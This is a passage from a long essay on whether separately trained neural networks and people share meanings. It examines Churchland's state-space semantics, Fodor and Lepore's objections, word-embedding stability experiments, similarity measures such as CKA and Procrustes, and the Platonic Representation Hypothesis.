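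Fodor and Lepore had asked why some meanings should be axes and others points, but here no meaning is an axis. The "paws" axis records how often a word appears near the word "paws" in texts, not whether the thing it names has paws. In models that learn their vectors by training a neural network, the axes usually don't have even that interpretation.

The number of dimensions still matters, because two words that are close together in one space may be far apart in another with an extra dimension. Grindrod and colleagues treat the number as a practical choice. A model with too few dimensions leaves out real differences between words, and one with too many has more than it needs, just as a circle fits in three dimensions but needs only two. Researchers can look for a good number by testing how well models with different numbers of dimensions perform on language tasks.

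Grindrod and colleagues compare words across spaces with different numbers of dimensions by looking at each word's nearest neighbours. If a word has the same hundred nearest neighbours in two spaces, that is a reason to think both represent it similarly. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky used neighbours in this way to study how English words have changed. They built a separate space for each historical period, aligned the spaces, and checked whether the neighbours of "awful" reflected its known shift from "awe-inspiring" to "very bad".

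The method gives an answer in the Nebraska case, where Fodor and Lepore said there was none. Ana's nearest neighbours for Nebraska presumably include Kansas and Iowa, with Guadalajara far down the list. If Ben has the same neighbours, their concepts of Nebraska are similar. The method is less sensitive than the distance-matrix correlation, which may be an advantage here. In network A, the nearest colour to blue is orange. It stays orange when the third unit's response to orange is 1, but changes to red when the response is 12.

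The comparison needs a way to match neighbours in one space with neighbours in the other. Words can be matched by spelling, but this would fail if two groups of people used all their words in the same patterns but for different things, since their neighbour lists would agree perfectly. Fodor and Lepore could fairly say that the method assumes we already know how to match the words, but that is a different objection from the one about dimensions. Grindrod and colleagues suggest replacing the space with a network graph, which has no dimensions to mismatch. Each word is a node, and links show which words occur together.

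### Dog breeders and other people

Fodor and Lepore had raised another difficulty in 1996, which arises even when two people's spaces have the same axes. Much of what a person knows about dogs is collateral information, which depends on that person's experience and isn't part of what "dog" means. If all of it affects the position of the dog concept, that position will differ from person to person. Comparing relative instead of absolute positions doesn't remove the difficulty, because moving one point changes its distances to the others.

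In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Calvo Garzón (2003) argues that Churchland can't use Laakso and Cottrell's experiments to answer this. Their networks received the colour samples in different encodings, but the networks in each comparison all learned from the same samples. Nobody had tested networks with different histories. Calvo Garzon (1999) reports in an earlier version of the argument, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, that Laakso, Cottrell and Churchland had all acknowledged in private that their replies didn't address the problem, and that Cottrell added that the experiments were never meant to.

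Calvo Garzón illustrates the challenge with a small network that learns to add two numbers. Each number is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, so there are 36 possible pairs. The network can learn to add all of them from only five well-spread examples. In one such set, four of the examples add a number to itself (0, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5) and the fifth adds 0.1 to 0.2, so the sums run from 0 to 1. A less representative set has fourteen pairs, twelve of which have sums between 0.2 and 0.4. A network trained on pairs like these needs more examples before it can add correctly.

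Calvo Garzón expects two networks trained on different but well-spread examples to arrange their hidden layers similarly. He expects a low correlation between a network trained on well-spread examples and one trained on a narrow set, even if both add perfectly. The network with well-spread examples is like a dog breeder, and the other is like someone who has met few dogs but has eventually learned to recognise them just as well. Yet we would naturally say that the two people share the concept of a dog.

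This is a prediction, and Calvo Garzón didn't measure the correlations. One could test it by running all 36 pairs through both trained networks and comparing the 630 distances from each. The distance measure requires both networks to respond to the same inputs during the comparison, but they need not have learned from the same examples.

The test would also need pairs of networks trained on the same examples from different starting weights. Without them, we couldn't tell whether a low correlation came from the training history, because two networks trained on exactly the same examples could both learn to add and still arrange their hidden layers differently. One network might copy the two numbers into its two hidden units and add them at the output. Another might compute the sum in one hidden unit and leave the other at 0. The pairs (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1) are then 0.28 apart in the first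 network's hidden layer and at the same point in the second's, though both networks output 0.4 for each pair.

The prediction isn't a problem for Shea, because if the breeder and the other person each have a cluster for dogs, both clusters can mean "dog", wherever they lie. Shea adds that identical content is still possible even if Laakso and Cottrell's score is the criterion. Two networks with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would get a perfect score. The challenge shows only that perfect scores will be rare in practice.

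Churchland would have to say that the breeder's concept of a dog differs somewhat from other people's. That seems acceptable if the difference is small. It would be much less acceptable if every difference in experience rearranged the whole space, because then people with different lives could hardly understand each other. We can measure how much the space changes, at least for models of word meaning.

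### What happens when the texts change

Grindrod and colleagues measured instability by building a model from one collection of texts, then adding more texts and rebuilding it. They distinguish absolute instability, which is change in where the points are, from differential instability, which is change in the relative distances between points. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication.

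Their first collection was a single novel, Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*. It is about 522,000 words long but very repetitive, with only 5,317 different words. For each word, they counted which words appeared within ten places on either side. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and counted again. The story lengthened the collection by only 0.3 per cent.

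It also contained 94 words that Stein never uses. Each word in the collection has its own axis, so the second space had 94 more dimensions than the first. This is a real example of the mismatch that Fodor and Lepore described. One of the new words, "nada", appears 21 times in the story. "Nada" could still be compared with words that only Stein uses, because both kinds of word appear near words that the two authors share.

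The word "know" hardly changed. Its cosine with "understand", its nearest neighbour, rose from 0.9523 to 0.9528, and its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway three times. With up to twenty nearby words counted for each use, Hemingway's story could add at most 60 entries to the roughly 28,000 from Stein. So "know" must have had values at or near zero on most of the new axes, like a third unit that barely responds.

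All nine of the nearest neighbours of "glass" changed. The original nine included "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade", and the new nine included "saucer", "waiter" and "table". Stein uses the word twice and Hemingway five times, so most of the evidence about it in the enlarged collection came from Hemingway's story, which is set in a café where the glasses are for drinking. Grindrod and colleagues see the change as a success, since a model of meaning should change when people start using a word differently.

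For a larger test, they used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word. Their version learns by predicting a missing word from the words around it. They trained one model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words, and another on the same articles plus the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which added 21 million words, or about 15 per cent.

The ten nearest neighbours of "can" were the same in both models, except that "tend" and "allows" swapped places at the end of the list. The word "atomism" changed less than "glass" did, even though it appears 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the philosophy encyclopedia. Its neighbours and their similarities changed noticeably, but seven of the ten stayed on the list, including "hermeneutics" and "teleological". "Stoics", "metaphysics" and "common-sense" were new.

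Grindrod and colleagues suggest why a larger collection might make even rare words more stable. Wikipedia contains little about atomism but a great deal about the words near it, and about the words near those. Once these words have stable positions, a rare word's position can vary less. They also cite Antoniak and Mimno (2018), who found that larger collections tend to give more stable models.

Some of the change in "atomism" may come from word2vec's random starting weights rather than from the added texts. Training word2vec twice on the same texts gives different vectors, so the coordinates in the two models would almost certainly have differed even without the encyclopedia, which is absolute instability. But random starts can also affect a word's neighbours, and Grindrod and colleagues compared only one model of each kind. Training several of each would show how much of the change came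 from the added texts.

The distinction between absolute and differential instability also explains less of the Stein experiment than they suggest. They treat the small changes in the cosines for "know" as changes in absolute location, but a cosine is a relation between two words, so by their own definition these are small differential changes. Only the order of the neighbours stayed exactly the same, and it is more stable because small changes in the cosines need not alter it. A holist who thinks that meaning depends on the exact distances must still accept that the meaning of "know" changed slightly when 1,500 words of Hemingway were added to Stein's novel.

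These experiments also don't fully meet the collateral information challenge. In both, the second collection contained all of the first, whereas the breeder's experience of dogs doesn't contain everyone else's. A closer test would be to train one model on Wikipedia alone and another on the philosophy encyclopedia alone, then compare the neighbours of the words they share. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, Grindrod and colleagues suggest that people with different histories might still understand each other because communication takes place where their networks of words overlap. Each person can know many words and connections that the other doesn't, as long as the words they use with each other have similar neighbours in both networks.

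Fodor and Lepore could still ask how similar is similar enough. Grindrod and colleagues think there may be no sharp line between success and failure in communication. They imagine a cook who asks a guest whether they like peas. The guest says yes, but is then served marrowfat peas, which they dislike. The cook and the guest had understood "peas" slightly differently, but neither noticed until dinner. If there is a line, Grindrod and colleagues think we would have to find it by observing when people complain that they have been misunderstood, because we can't determine it from the model's geometry.

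## Choosing which differences a comparison should ignore

We can ask in what respect two networks must be similar, as well as how similar they must be. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar says almost nothing unless we specify the respect. Any two things have some property in common, and counting shared properties doesn't distinguish more similar pairs from less similar ones. Goodman treats properties as classes of things. If the world contained only a tomato, a strawberry and a lime, the tomato and the strawberry would belong to two classes together, the class of those two and the class of all three. The tomato and the lime would also share two classes. In a world of *n* things, any two share 2<sup>n−2</sup> classes, so by this count every pair is equally similar.

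Goodman argues that we can't settle a comparison by counting only the important properties, because which properties are important depends on the purpose. At an airport, an onlooker may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot is mainly concerned with its weight and the passengers with who owns it and where it is going. Goodman says that which bags are alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and in what circumstances.

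A formula for the similarity of two networks specifies the respect in which they are compared, by determining which differences between their activation vectors count and how much. But anyone who doubts that the networks have similar contents can just as well doubt that the formula picks out the right differences. There are also many formulas to choose from. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams mentions a review that found well over thirty methods in use.

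### Five families of measures

The measures differ mainly in their invariances, the changes to a space that leave the score unaltered. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges the common invariances in a hierarchy. Reorderings of the units are the narrowest class of changes. They are included in rotations and reflections, which are included in invertible linear transformations. These last can also stretch or slant a space, but not flatten it. A measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave the representation equivalent, and which changes do so depends on the case. For example, ignoring rotations makes no sense for word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". On the absolute account, the same would hold for activation spaces in general.

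In the formulas below, *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activation vectors for the same *m* inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. We first subtract each unit's average activation, which removes any shift.

The distance-matrix correlation ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. It typically fails in the way Townsend found in small face networks, where large differences between categories hid a mismatch in how the categories were arranged.

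Machine-learning researchers more often use centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Instead of distances, it starts from inner products, the sums of the products of matching coordinates. CKA makes a table of these for every pair of inputs in each network, treats each table as one long list, and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

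$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^T, YY^T\rangle}{\lVert XX^T\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^T\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^TX\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^TX\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^TY\rVert_F}$$

Here ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ignores the same changes as the distance-matrix correlation. Williams points out that adding a centring step to representational similarity analysis makes it equivalent to CKA. Without that step, the two can differ a good deal, partly because CKA runs only from 0 to 1.

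Procrustes distance comes from rotating or reflecting one space to fit the other as well as possible and measuring what is left over:

$$\min_{Q}\,\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F \quad\text{with } Q^TQ = I$$

If we rescale both spaces to the same size, we can turn the Procrustes result into a similarity score, Σ*s*<sub>i</sub> / (‖*X*‖<sub>F</sub>‖*Y*‖<sub>F</sub>). The singular values *s*<sub>i</sub> measure how strongly the two networks vary together along each shared direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA adds the squares of these values. If they are 10 and 1, the stronger direction contributes 91 per cent of the sum for Procrustes and 99 per cent for CKA.

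Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both very close to a third can't be far from each other, which is useful in a measure of shared meaning. A drawback is that *X* and *Y* need the same number of columns. Comparing networks of different widths therefore requires padding the narrower one with zeros or compressing the wider one, and the definition doesn't specify how far to compress.

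Linear regression allows more than rotation. It asks what share of the variation in one network's activations a weighted sum of the other's can predict:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

The matrix *B* can stretch and shear as well as rotate. The score depends on the direction of prediction, since a large network may predict a small one perfectly but not the reverse. Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, treats both networks alike. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as highly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation of either network, whereas regression ignores them only in the network that does the predicting. Because CCA doesn't take into account how much the activations vary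 along a direction, a low-variance direction that is mostly noise can count as much as a high-variance one.

The last family compares neighbours. If *N*<sub>k</sub>(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in a network, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

A comparison based on nearest neighbours ignores any change that leaves each point's neighbours the same, so it can miss large differences in how whole clusters are arranged. A hybrid called CKNNA, which *RL's Razor* (2025) credits to Huh and colleagues, computes CKA only from pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks.

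Comparing other networks with network A shows that these measures can give very different results. Network A responds to red with (0, 0), to orange with (3, 0) and to blue with (3, 4). Suppose another network gives the same responses except that its second unit is ten times as active, so it responds to blue with (3, 40). Network C has the same responses as A, but with those for orange and blue swapped.

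| Measure | Ignores | Typical failure | A and stretched A | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-matrix correlation | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | Large distances hide small ones | 0.87 | −1 |
| CKA | The same | Strongest directions dominate | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Procrustes similarity, after rescaling | The same | Needs equal numbers of dimensions | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Linear regression and CCA | Invertible linear changes, shift | Perfect fit with few inputs | 1 | 1 |
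| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | Changes that keep each nearest neighbour | Misses the arrangement of clusters | 1 | 0 |

Stretching changes the three distances from 3, 5 and 4 to 3, 40.1 and 40. Blue is now so far from the other colours that its distances to red and orange are nearly equal, which lowers the distance-matrix correlation. The linear fit stays perfect because a linear map can divide the second coordinate by ten.

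In the last column, Procrustes gives networks A and C a score of 0.83, even though their distances have a correlation of −1, because a reflection brings one triangle fairly close to the other. CKA gives them 0.53, which is hard to classify as high or low. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) remarks that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning. Linear regression and CCA treat A and C as identical.

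### Three points are too few

To turn A into C, we keep each point's first coordinate x and replace its second coordinate y with (4/3)x − y. This sends orange from (3, 0) to (3, 4) and blue from (3, 4) to (3, 0), and leaves red at (0, 0). But we learn nothing about A and C from the perfect fit, because a linear map with a shift can fit any triangle in a plane onto any other, just as a straight line can pass through any two points.

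Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both layers have at least as many units as there are inputs, and no activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, then any measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives the same score whatever the two layers represent. Such cases are common, since some layers in image networks have more units than the training set has images.

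One remedy is to test the fit on inputs that were not used to make it. If A responds to yellow with (1, 3), the map predicts that C will respond with (1, −1.67), and we can check whether it does. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does this for the measures that involve fitting. It divides the inputs into five parts, fits on four, scores the fit on the fifth, and averages the scores after each part has been held out once.

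CKA has a milder form of the problem. In a space with many dimensions, random activation vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so each network's table has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. The two tables then look alike even if the networks are unrelated. For two layers of *n* units with purely random activity, compared on *m* inputs, CKA is roughly *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is 0.9 for 900 units and 100 inputs. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that CKA can report spurious similarity, depending on the ratio of units to inputs. A corrected version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal largely avoids this. The distance-matrix correlation avoids it too, because it subtracts the average distance.

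### The same distances from different features

A high similarity score can mislead even when it is based on many inputs. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) imagine one system that registers only how objects reflect light and another that registers only their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and round, while dogs are neither. If reflectance and shape vary together like this across all the test objects, the two systems will have similar distance matrices although they respond to different properties.

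Dujmović and colleagues produced the effect in real networks. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories and others on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. The networks trained with the pixel learned to rely on it entirely. They classified photographs perfectly when it was there and hardly better than chance when it wasn't. For one of these networks, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions to mirror the distances between categories in the ordinary network, so categories that were close together there had pixels close together in the image.

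This network's distances on photographs with the pixels matched the ordinary network's about as well as two ordinarily trained networks' distances match each other. Scores were much lower when the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed them. All the pixel networks scored low on photographs without the pixels.

The same trick worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that used only a small patch in each picture matched the brain data as well as a network trained on natural images did. In these tests, Dujmović and colleagues had arranged the patches to mirror the brain's distances. In a further experiment, they chose the positions without consulting the brain data. They put the pixels for animate things near each other and away from those for inanimate things, and within the animate group they put faces near faces and bodies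 near bodies. The resulting network matched the distances in human brain data as well as an ordinarily trained network did. Things that are alike in one respect are often alike in several, so a network may score well by responding to any one of those similarities. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this explains particular published results.

Laakso and Cottrell pair points by the input that produced them, which shows that two networks respond to the same picture but not that they respond to the same property of it. The pixel network passes their test because the same photograph of a dog produces the paired points and the distances match, even though this network responds to a pixel and the other responds to the dog. This weakens the defence that their measure includes the causal half of Churchland's theory as well as the distances.

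Dujmović and colleagues consider a holist who says that representations are just patterns of similarity, so the two networks do represent the same things. They answer that the scores depend on which pictures one uses. A holist who accepted a single test would have to say that the networks share their contents only when the pixels are present. The holist would do better to require the distances to match over every input the networks might receive. The pixel network would then fail, as it should, but no finite test could prove that two networks pass.

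### Changing the score but not the behaviour

The pixel network behaves differently from the ordinary one on ordinary photographs, so a wider choice of inputs reveals the difference. Scores can also change when behaviour stays the same on every input. Suppose network A gains a third unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, so it can't affect the output. If this unit responds to orange with 12 and to the other colours with 0, the distance-matrix correlation with the original network is −0.85, as before, and CKA is only 0.43.

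An idle unit can also raise a score. Suppose A and C each gain an idle unit that responds to red with 12 and to the other colours with 0. The distance-matrix correlation between them rises from −1 to 0.99 and CKA rises from 0.53 to 0.99, although orange and blue are still the wrong way round. This happens because the idle unit now accounts for most of the variation in both networks and responds identically in both.

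Similarly, Davari and colleagues showed that one can drive CKA to arbitrary values in full-sized networks without materially changing what the networks compute (cited in Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*).

Researchers disagree about whether a few strong directions dominating the score is a fault. Kornblith and colleagues observe that distances between inputs depend mainly on the largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They count this in favour of using distances, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large components. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt see a risk in this. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), they found that CKA was not sensitive enough to the removal of principal components, and that a weighted version of CCA was too sensitive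 to differences in random starting weights.

### Testing the measures

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed judging a measure by whether it responds to changes that affect what a network can do. In the language model BERT, for example, the choice of layer strongly affects how well a simple classifier can extract the answers to a task, but retraining from a different random start has little effect. A good measure should therefore give large differences between layers and small ones between random starts. On two language tasks, CKA and Procrustes did this better than weighted CCA. On the vision tasks, CKA and Procrustes were about equally good, and there were too few inputs to compute the CCA score.

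Khaous and Wisniewski used a standard from outside the networks. Phoneticians can locate each vowel in a plane by measuring the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which gives an independent measure of which vowels are close together. The study compared this arrangement in fifteen languages with 27 representations of speech, including trained models, untrained models and simple acoustic measurements. The distance-matrix correlation, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Without the untrained models and other controls, these correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

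The choice of vowels made a bigger difference to the scores. Trained models had an advantage of about 0.05 over the acoustic measurements, but two random selections of five English vowels gave advantages that differed by 0.146 on average. The number of vowels had no measurable effect. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03, which made the weak ones look better than they were. The exact figures may not apply to other subjects, but they show that the answer to Goodman's question depends on the choice of inputs as well as the formula. Researchers report the choice of inputs less carefully than the formula.

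Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that the standard measures ignore too much. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits and pushed some of them towards having specialist units, each responding mainly to one digit. Both kinds of network were about 98.5 per cent accurate and had CKA scores of 0.976. Their distance-matrix correlations were 0.958 without specialists and 0.961 with them. Bertram and colleagues then compared the units instead of the inputs, treating each unit as a point located by its responses to all the inputs and measuring how well the distances between units in one network could match those in another. On this measure, similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

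They call this a fundamental weakness of the standard measures, and it is one for anyone who wants to know how a network works inside. But Churchland gave up on individual axes deliberately. On the relative account, it makes no difference whether one specialist or a group of generalists responds to a seven. However, the networks with specialists also got slightly fewer heavily blurred digits right, 28 per cent instead of 32, and the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

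In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) point to another kind of difference that the distance-matrix correlation misses. They placed 1,000 points on the surface of a doughnut and then flattened the doughnut into a ring. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.986, even though a doughnut's surface has two independent loops and a ring has only one. Their alternative, persistent homology, links all points closer together than a certain radius and gradually increases the radius. It records when clusters, loops and hollows appear and vanish, and treats those that last over a wide range of radii as real features of the shape.

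Persistent homology does not use the labels of the points. This lets researchers compare studies that used different stimuli, but it makes the method by itself unsuitable as a test of shared content. Networks A and C form the same triangle, so persistent homology cannot tell them apart.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, keep the labels and simplify the distances instead. They choose a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u* and replace each distance *d* with

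$$g(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d \le l \\ \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & l < d < u \\ 1 & d \ge u \end{cases}$$

Very small distances may be mostly noise, and differences among very large ones may not matter, because once a brain can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving their points further apart adds nothing. With thresholds at 60 and 80 per cent of the largest distance, network A's distances of 3, 5 and 4 become 0, 1 and 1. The stretched network's distances become the same values, so the two networks have a correlation of 1. A and C still differ, with a correlation of −0.5. In tests on brain scans and artificial networks, the method was about as good as standard representational similarity analysis at identifying corresponding brain regions and layers, so discarding this information at least did little harm.

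### What the next layer can read out

Goodman's luggage example suggests a way to choose among these measures. Which similarities are relevant depends on who uses the comparison, and inside a network, a layer's activations matter because of what the next layer computes from them. Perhaps a measure should ignore exactly those changes that the next layer's weights can undo, which include any invertible linear transformation, not just a reordering of the units.

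Kornblith and colleagues report that earlier researchers used this argument to defend CCA. The argument poses a problem for the relative account of content. If network A's hidden units are rectifiers, we can make one of them ten times as active and adjust its outgoing weights so that the network's output never changes. When we rescale the second unit this way, the distance-matrix correlation between the original and rescaled networks is 0.87. When we rescale the first unit instead, the correlation is only 0.01, and orange's nearest neighbour changes from red to blue. The relative account then implies that the original and rescaled networks have different concepts of orange, although no test of their behaviour could reveal the difference. The absolute account had the same problem when two units were exchanged.

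Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale matters for learning. When a network learns, each outgoing weight changes in proportion to its unit's activity. If a unit is ten times as active, its outgoing weights change ten times as much, and each change has ten times the effect on the output, so the first round of training on a new example changes the unit's contribution a hundred times as much. The two networks behave alike now but would soon diverge if trained further. Churchland had already said that systems with the same partitions might learn differently. But this may not be a difference in meaning. We don't usually say that two students who understand a word equally well mean different things by it just because one would learn something new about it faster.

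Ignoring every invertible linear transformation ignores too much. With enough units, some set of weights could extract almost any grouping of the inputs, which is why A and C fitted perfectly. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* mentions a result that many standard measures amount to comparing the best possible linear readouts, which may not be the ones the networks use. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that CKA, representational similarity analysis and a version of CCA depend only on a layer's own activations, so networks with a perfect similarity score can still differ elsewhere.

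One could take the actual weights into account by comparing distances between the weighted sums that the next layer receives instead of between activation vectors. The stretched network would then match the original perfectly, and idle units would have no effect because their weights are zero. This is the simplest form of Shea's suggestion that distances should count according to their effects on the next layer. But A and C would also match if C's outgoing weights happened to undo the exchange of orange and blue, because we would be comparing the next layer's inputs. If we applied the same reasoning to that layer and each one after it, we would compare only the networks' outputs, and distances in the hidden layers would no longer contribute to content.

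Churchland's account therefore needs a scale for distances that comes neither from the raw activations nor entirely from the output. Brains may have one, because neurons are noisy. If every neuron's activity fluctuates by about the same amount, a tenfold larger difference in activity is much easier to detect, so the size of the difference can affect which colours a person confuses. We could then measure distance by how reliably a brain can tell two things apart. An artificial network without noise has no such scale, so the relative account is easier to defend for brains.

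Lin and Kriegeskorte's point about large distances still applies even in brains. If a person never confuses red with blue, this scale can't compare the distance between them with the distance between two other colours that the person never confuses. That would narrow Churchland's holism considerably, because a concept's content would depend mainly on nearby concepts and not on its exact distance from all the others.

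## How far separately trained networks agree

The relative account can explain shared meaning only if separately trained networks arrange their points in similar ways. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks did, but they were small and nearly all learned the same five colour names. Later studies of other tasks and much larger networks have found levels of agreement that vary widely.

### Colours and faces

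Townsend trained 660 networks on measurements of light reflected from colour samples. The samples came from the Munsell system, which orders colours by hue, lightness and saturation according to how people see them. Each network learned to report only one of these three properties, and the hidden layers had between 2 and 25 units. Half of the tasks used Laakso and Cottrell's 627 samples. The other half used 1,269 samples with finer measurements and ten hues instead of five. For every pair of networks with the same task and data, Townsend calculated the same three correlations as for the face networks. The averages were:

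| Task | Prototypes | All samples | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hues | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 8 lightness levels | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 7 saturation levels | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 hues | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 8 lightness levels, larger set | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 7 saturation levels, larger set | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The arrangement of the prototypes also matched the order people perceive among colours. Townsend placed the hues at equal intervals around a circle, and the levels of lightness and saturation along straight lines. Distances in these figures correlated with distances between the networks' prototypes at 0.89 to 0.97. Networks that received the same light but had different tasks agreed much less, at 0.07 to 0.57, so the arrangement depended on the task as well as the input.

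For faces, networks with 80 hidden units largely agreed about which people lie close together, but networks with 5 to 25 hardly agreed at all. Why are colours stable in small networks when faces are not?

Part of the explanation may be that the arrangement was already present in the colour networks' input. Townsend averaged the raw light measurements for each category and found that the distances between these averages correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances between the hidden-layer prototypes. Neighbouring hues reflect similar light, and a network can keep that order. By contrast, a network that only has to name ten people can do so equally well whichever of them lie close together in its activation space.

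The wider face networks may agree because they keep more of the similarities between the photographs. A large number of units with random starting weights roughly preserves the distances between inputs, while a small number does so less reliably. Comparing the hidden layers with the raw pixels would test this explanation. The agreement need not reflect resemblance as people see it. Townsend looked at which faces one of the 80-unit networks placed closest together and found it unclear whether people would agree. These networks also may not separate men from women, although Churchland's favourite face network did. That network was trained differently. Its hidden layer first learned, without any labels, to compress the photographs so that the network could reproduce them. Its designers then trained only the connections from the hidden layer to the outputs, including those for sex.

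Townsend also used prototypes to answer Calvo Garzón, who had objected that Laakso and Cottrell compared only networks with identical training samples. Two networks can each have a prototype for red even if they had no red training samples in common. When Townsend compared the five-hue networks with the ten-hue networks, the prototypes for the five hues they shared correlated at 0.90. This is encouraging, but the larger collection included counterparts of all 627 samples in the smaller one, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one network is trained on a wide range of reds and another on only a few unusual ones.

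### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that large networks with different designs, training tasks and kinds of data are converging on one way of representing the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The researchers compare pictures and sentences to shadows of the same events, and they expect networks trained on either to increasingly recover the structure of those events.

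Huh and colleagues score two networks by how much each input's ten nearest neighbours overlap between them, rather than by comparing distances. They chose this measure after CKA, which compares the whole arrangement, showed only a very weak trend. They also argue that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. Churchland could hardly agree, since on his account every distance contributes to content.

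"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, and tested how many of 19 other image-classification tasks each model could solve. The models that solved most of the tasks had similar sets of nearest neighbours for each photograph, while the weaker models differed more.

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models received the pictures and the language models received the captions, with each pair treated as one matched input. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models and did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. But the highest agreement scores were only about 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated networks would share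 about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer arrangements work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. If there is a best arrangement, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, a tendency the researchers think grows stronger with size.

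They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together. With enough data and a smooth enough world, the inner product of the two activation vectors then approaches

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant, where *P*(*a*,*b*) is the probability that the two occur near each other. *K* is zero if they do so only as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same ones. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and sentences, and so are the values of *K*. The constant cancels when we calculate distances, so a vision network and a language network would have the same distances without sharing any inputs.

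Huh and colleagues built one colour space from how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and two more from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. All three roughly resembled the arrangement that people perceive. A network trained only on text can therefore place orange near red and far from blue, as Churchland's relative account requires.

Real captions do not meet the argument's main condition, because many different pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that agreement rose when captions were more detailed. They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share may set an upper limit on agreement.

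### Correcting the scores

Some later work accepts the hypothesis as largely established. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". It adds that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement, since every comparison also depends on the inputs used. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports supporting evidence from networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, with limits that depend on the networks' architecture. Other researchers have re-examined the original measurements and found problems.

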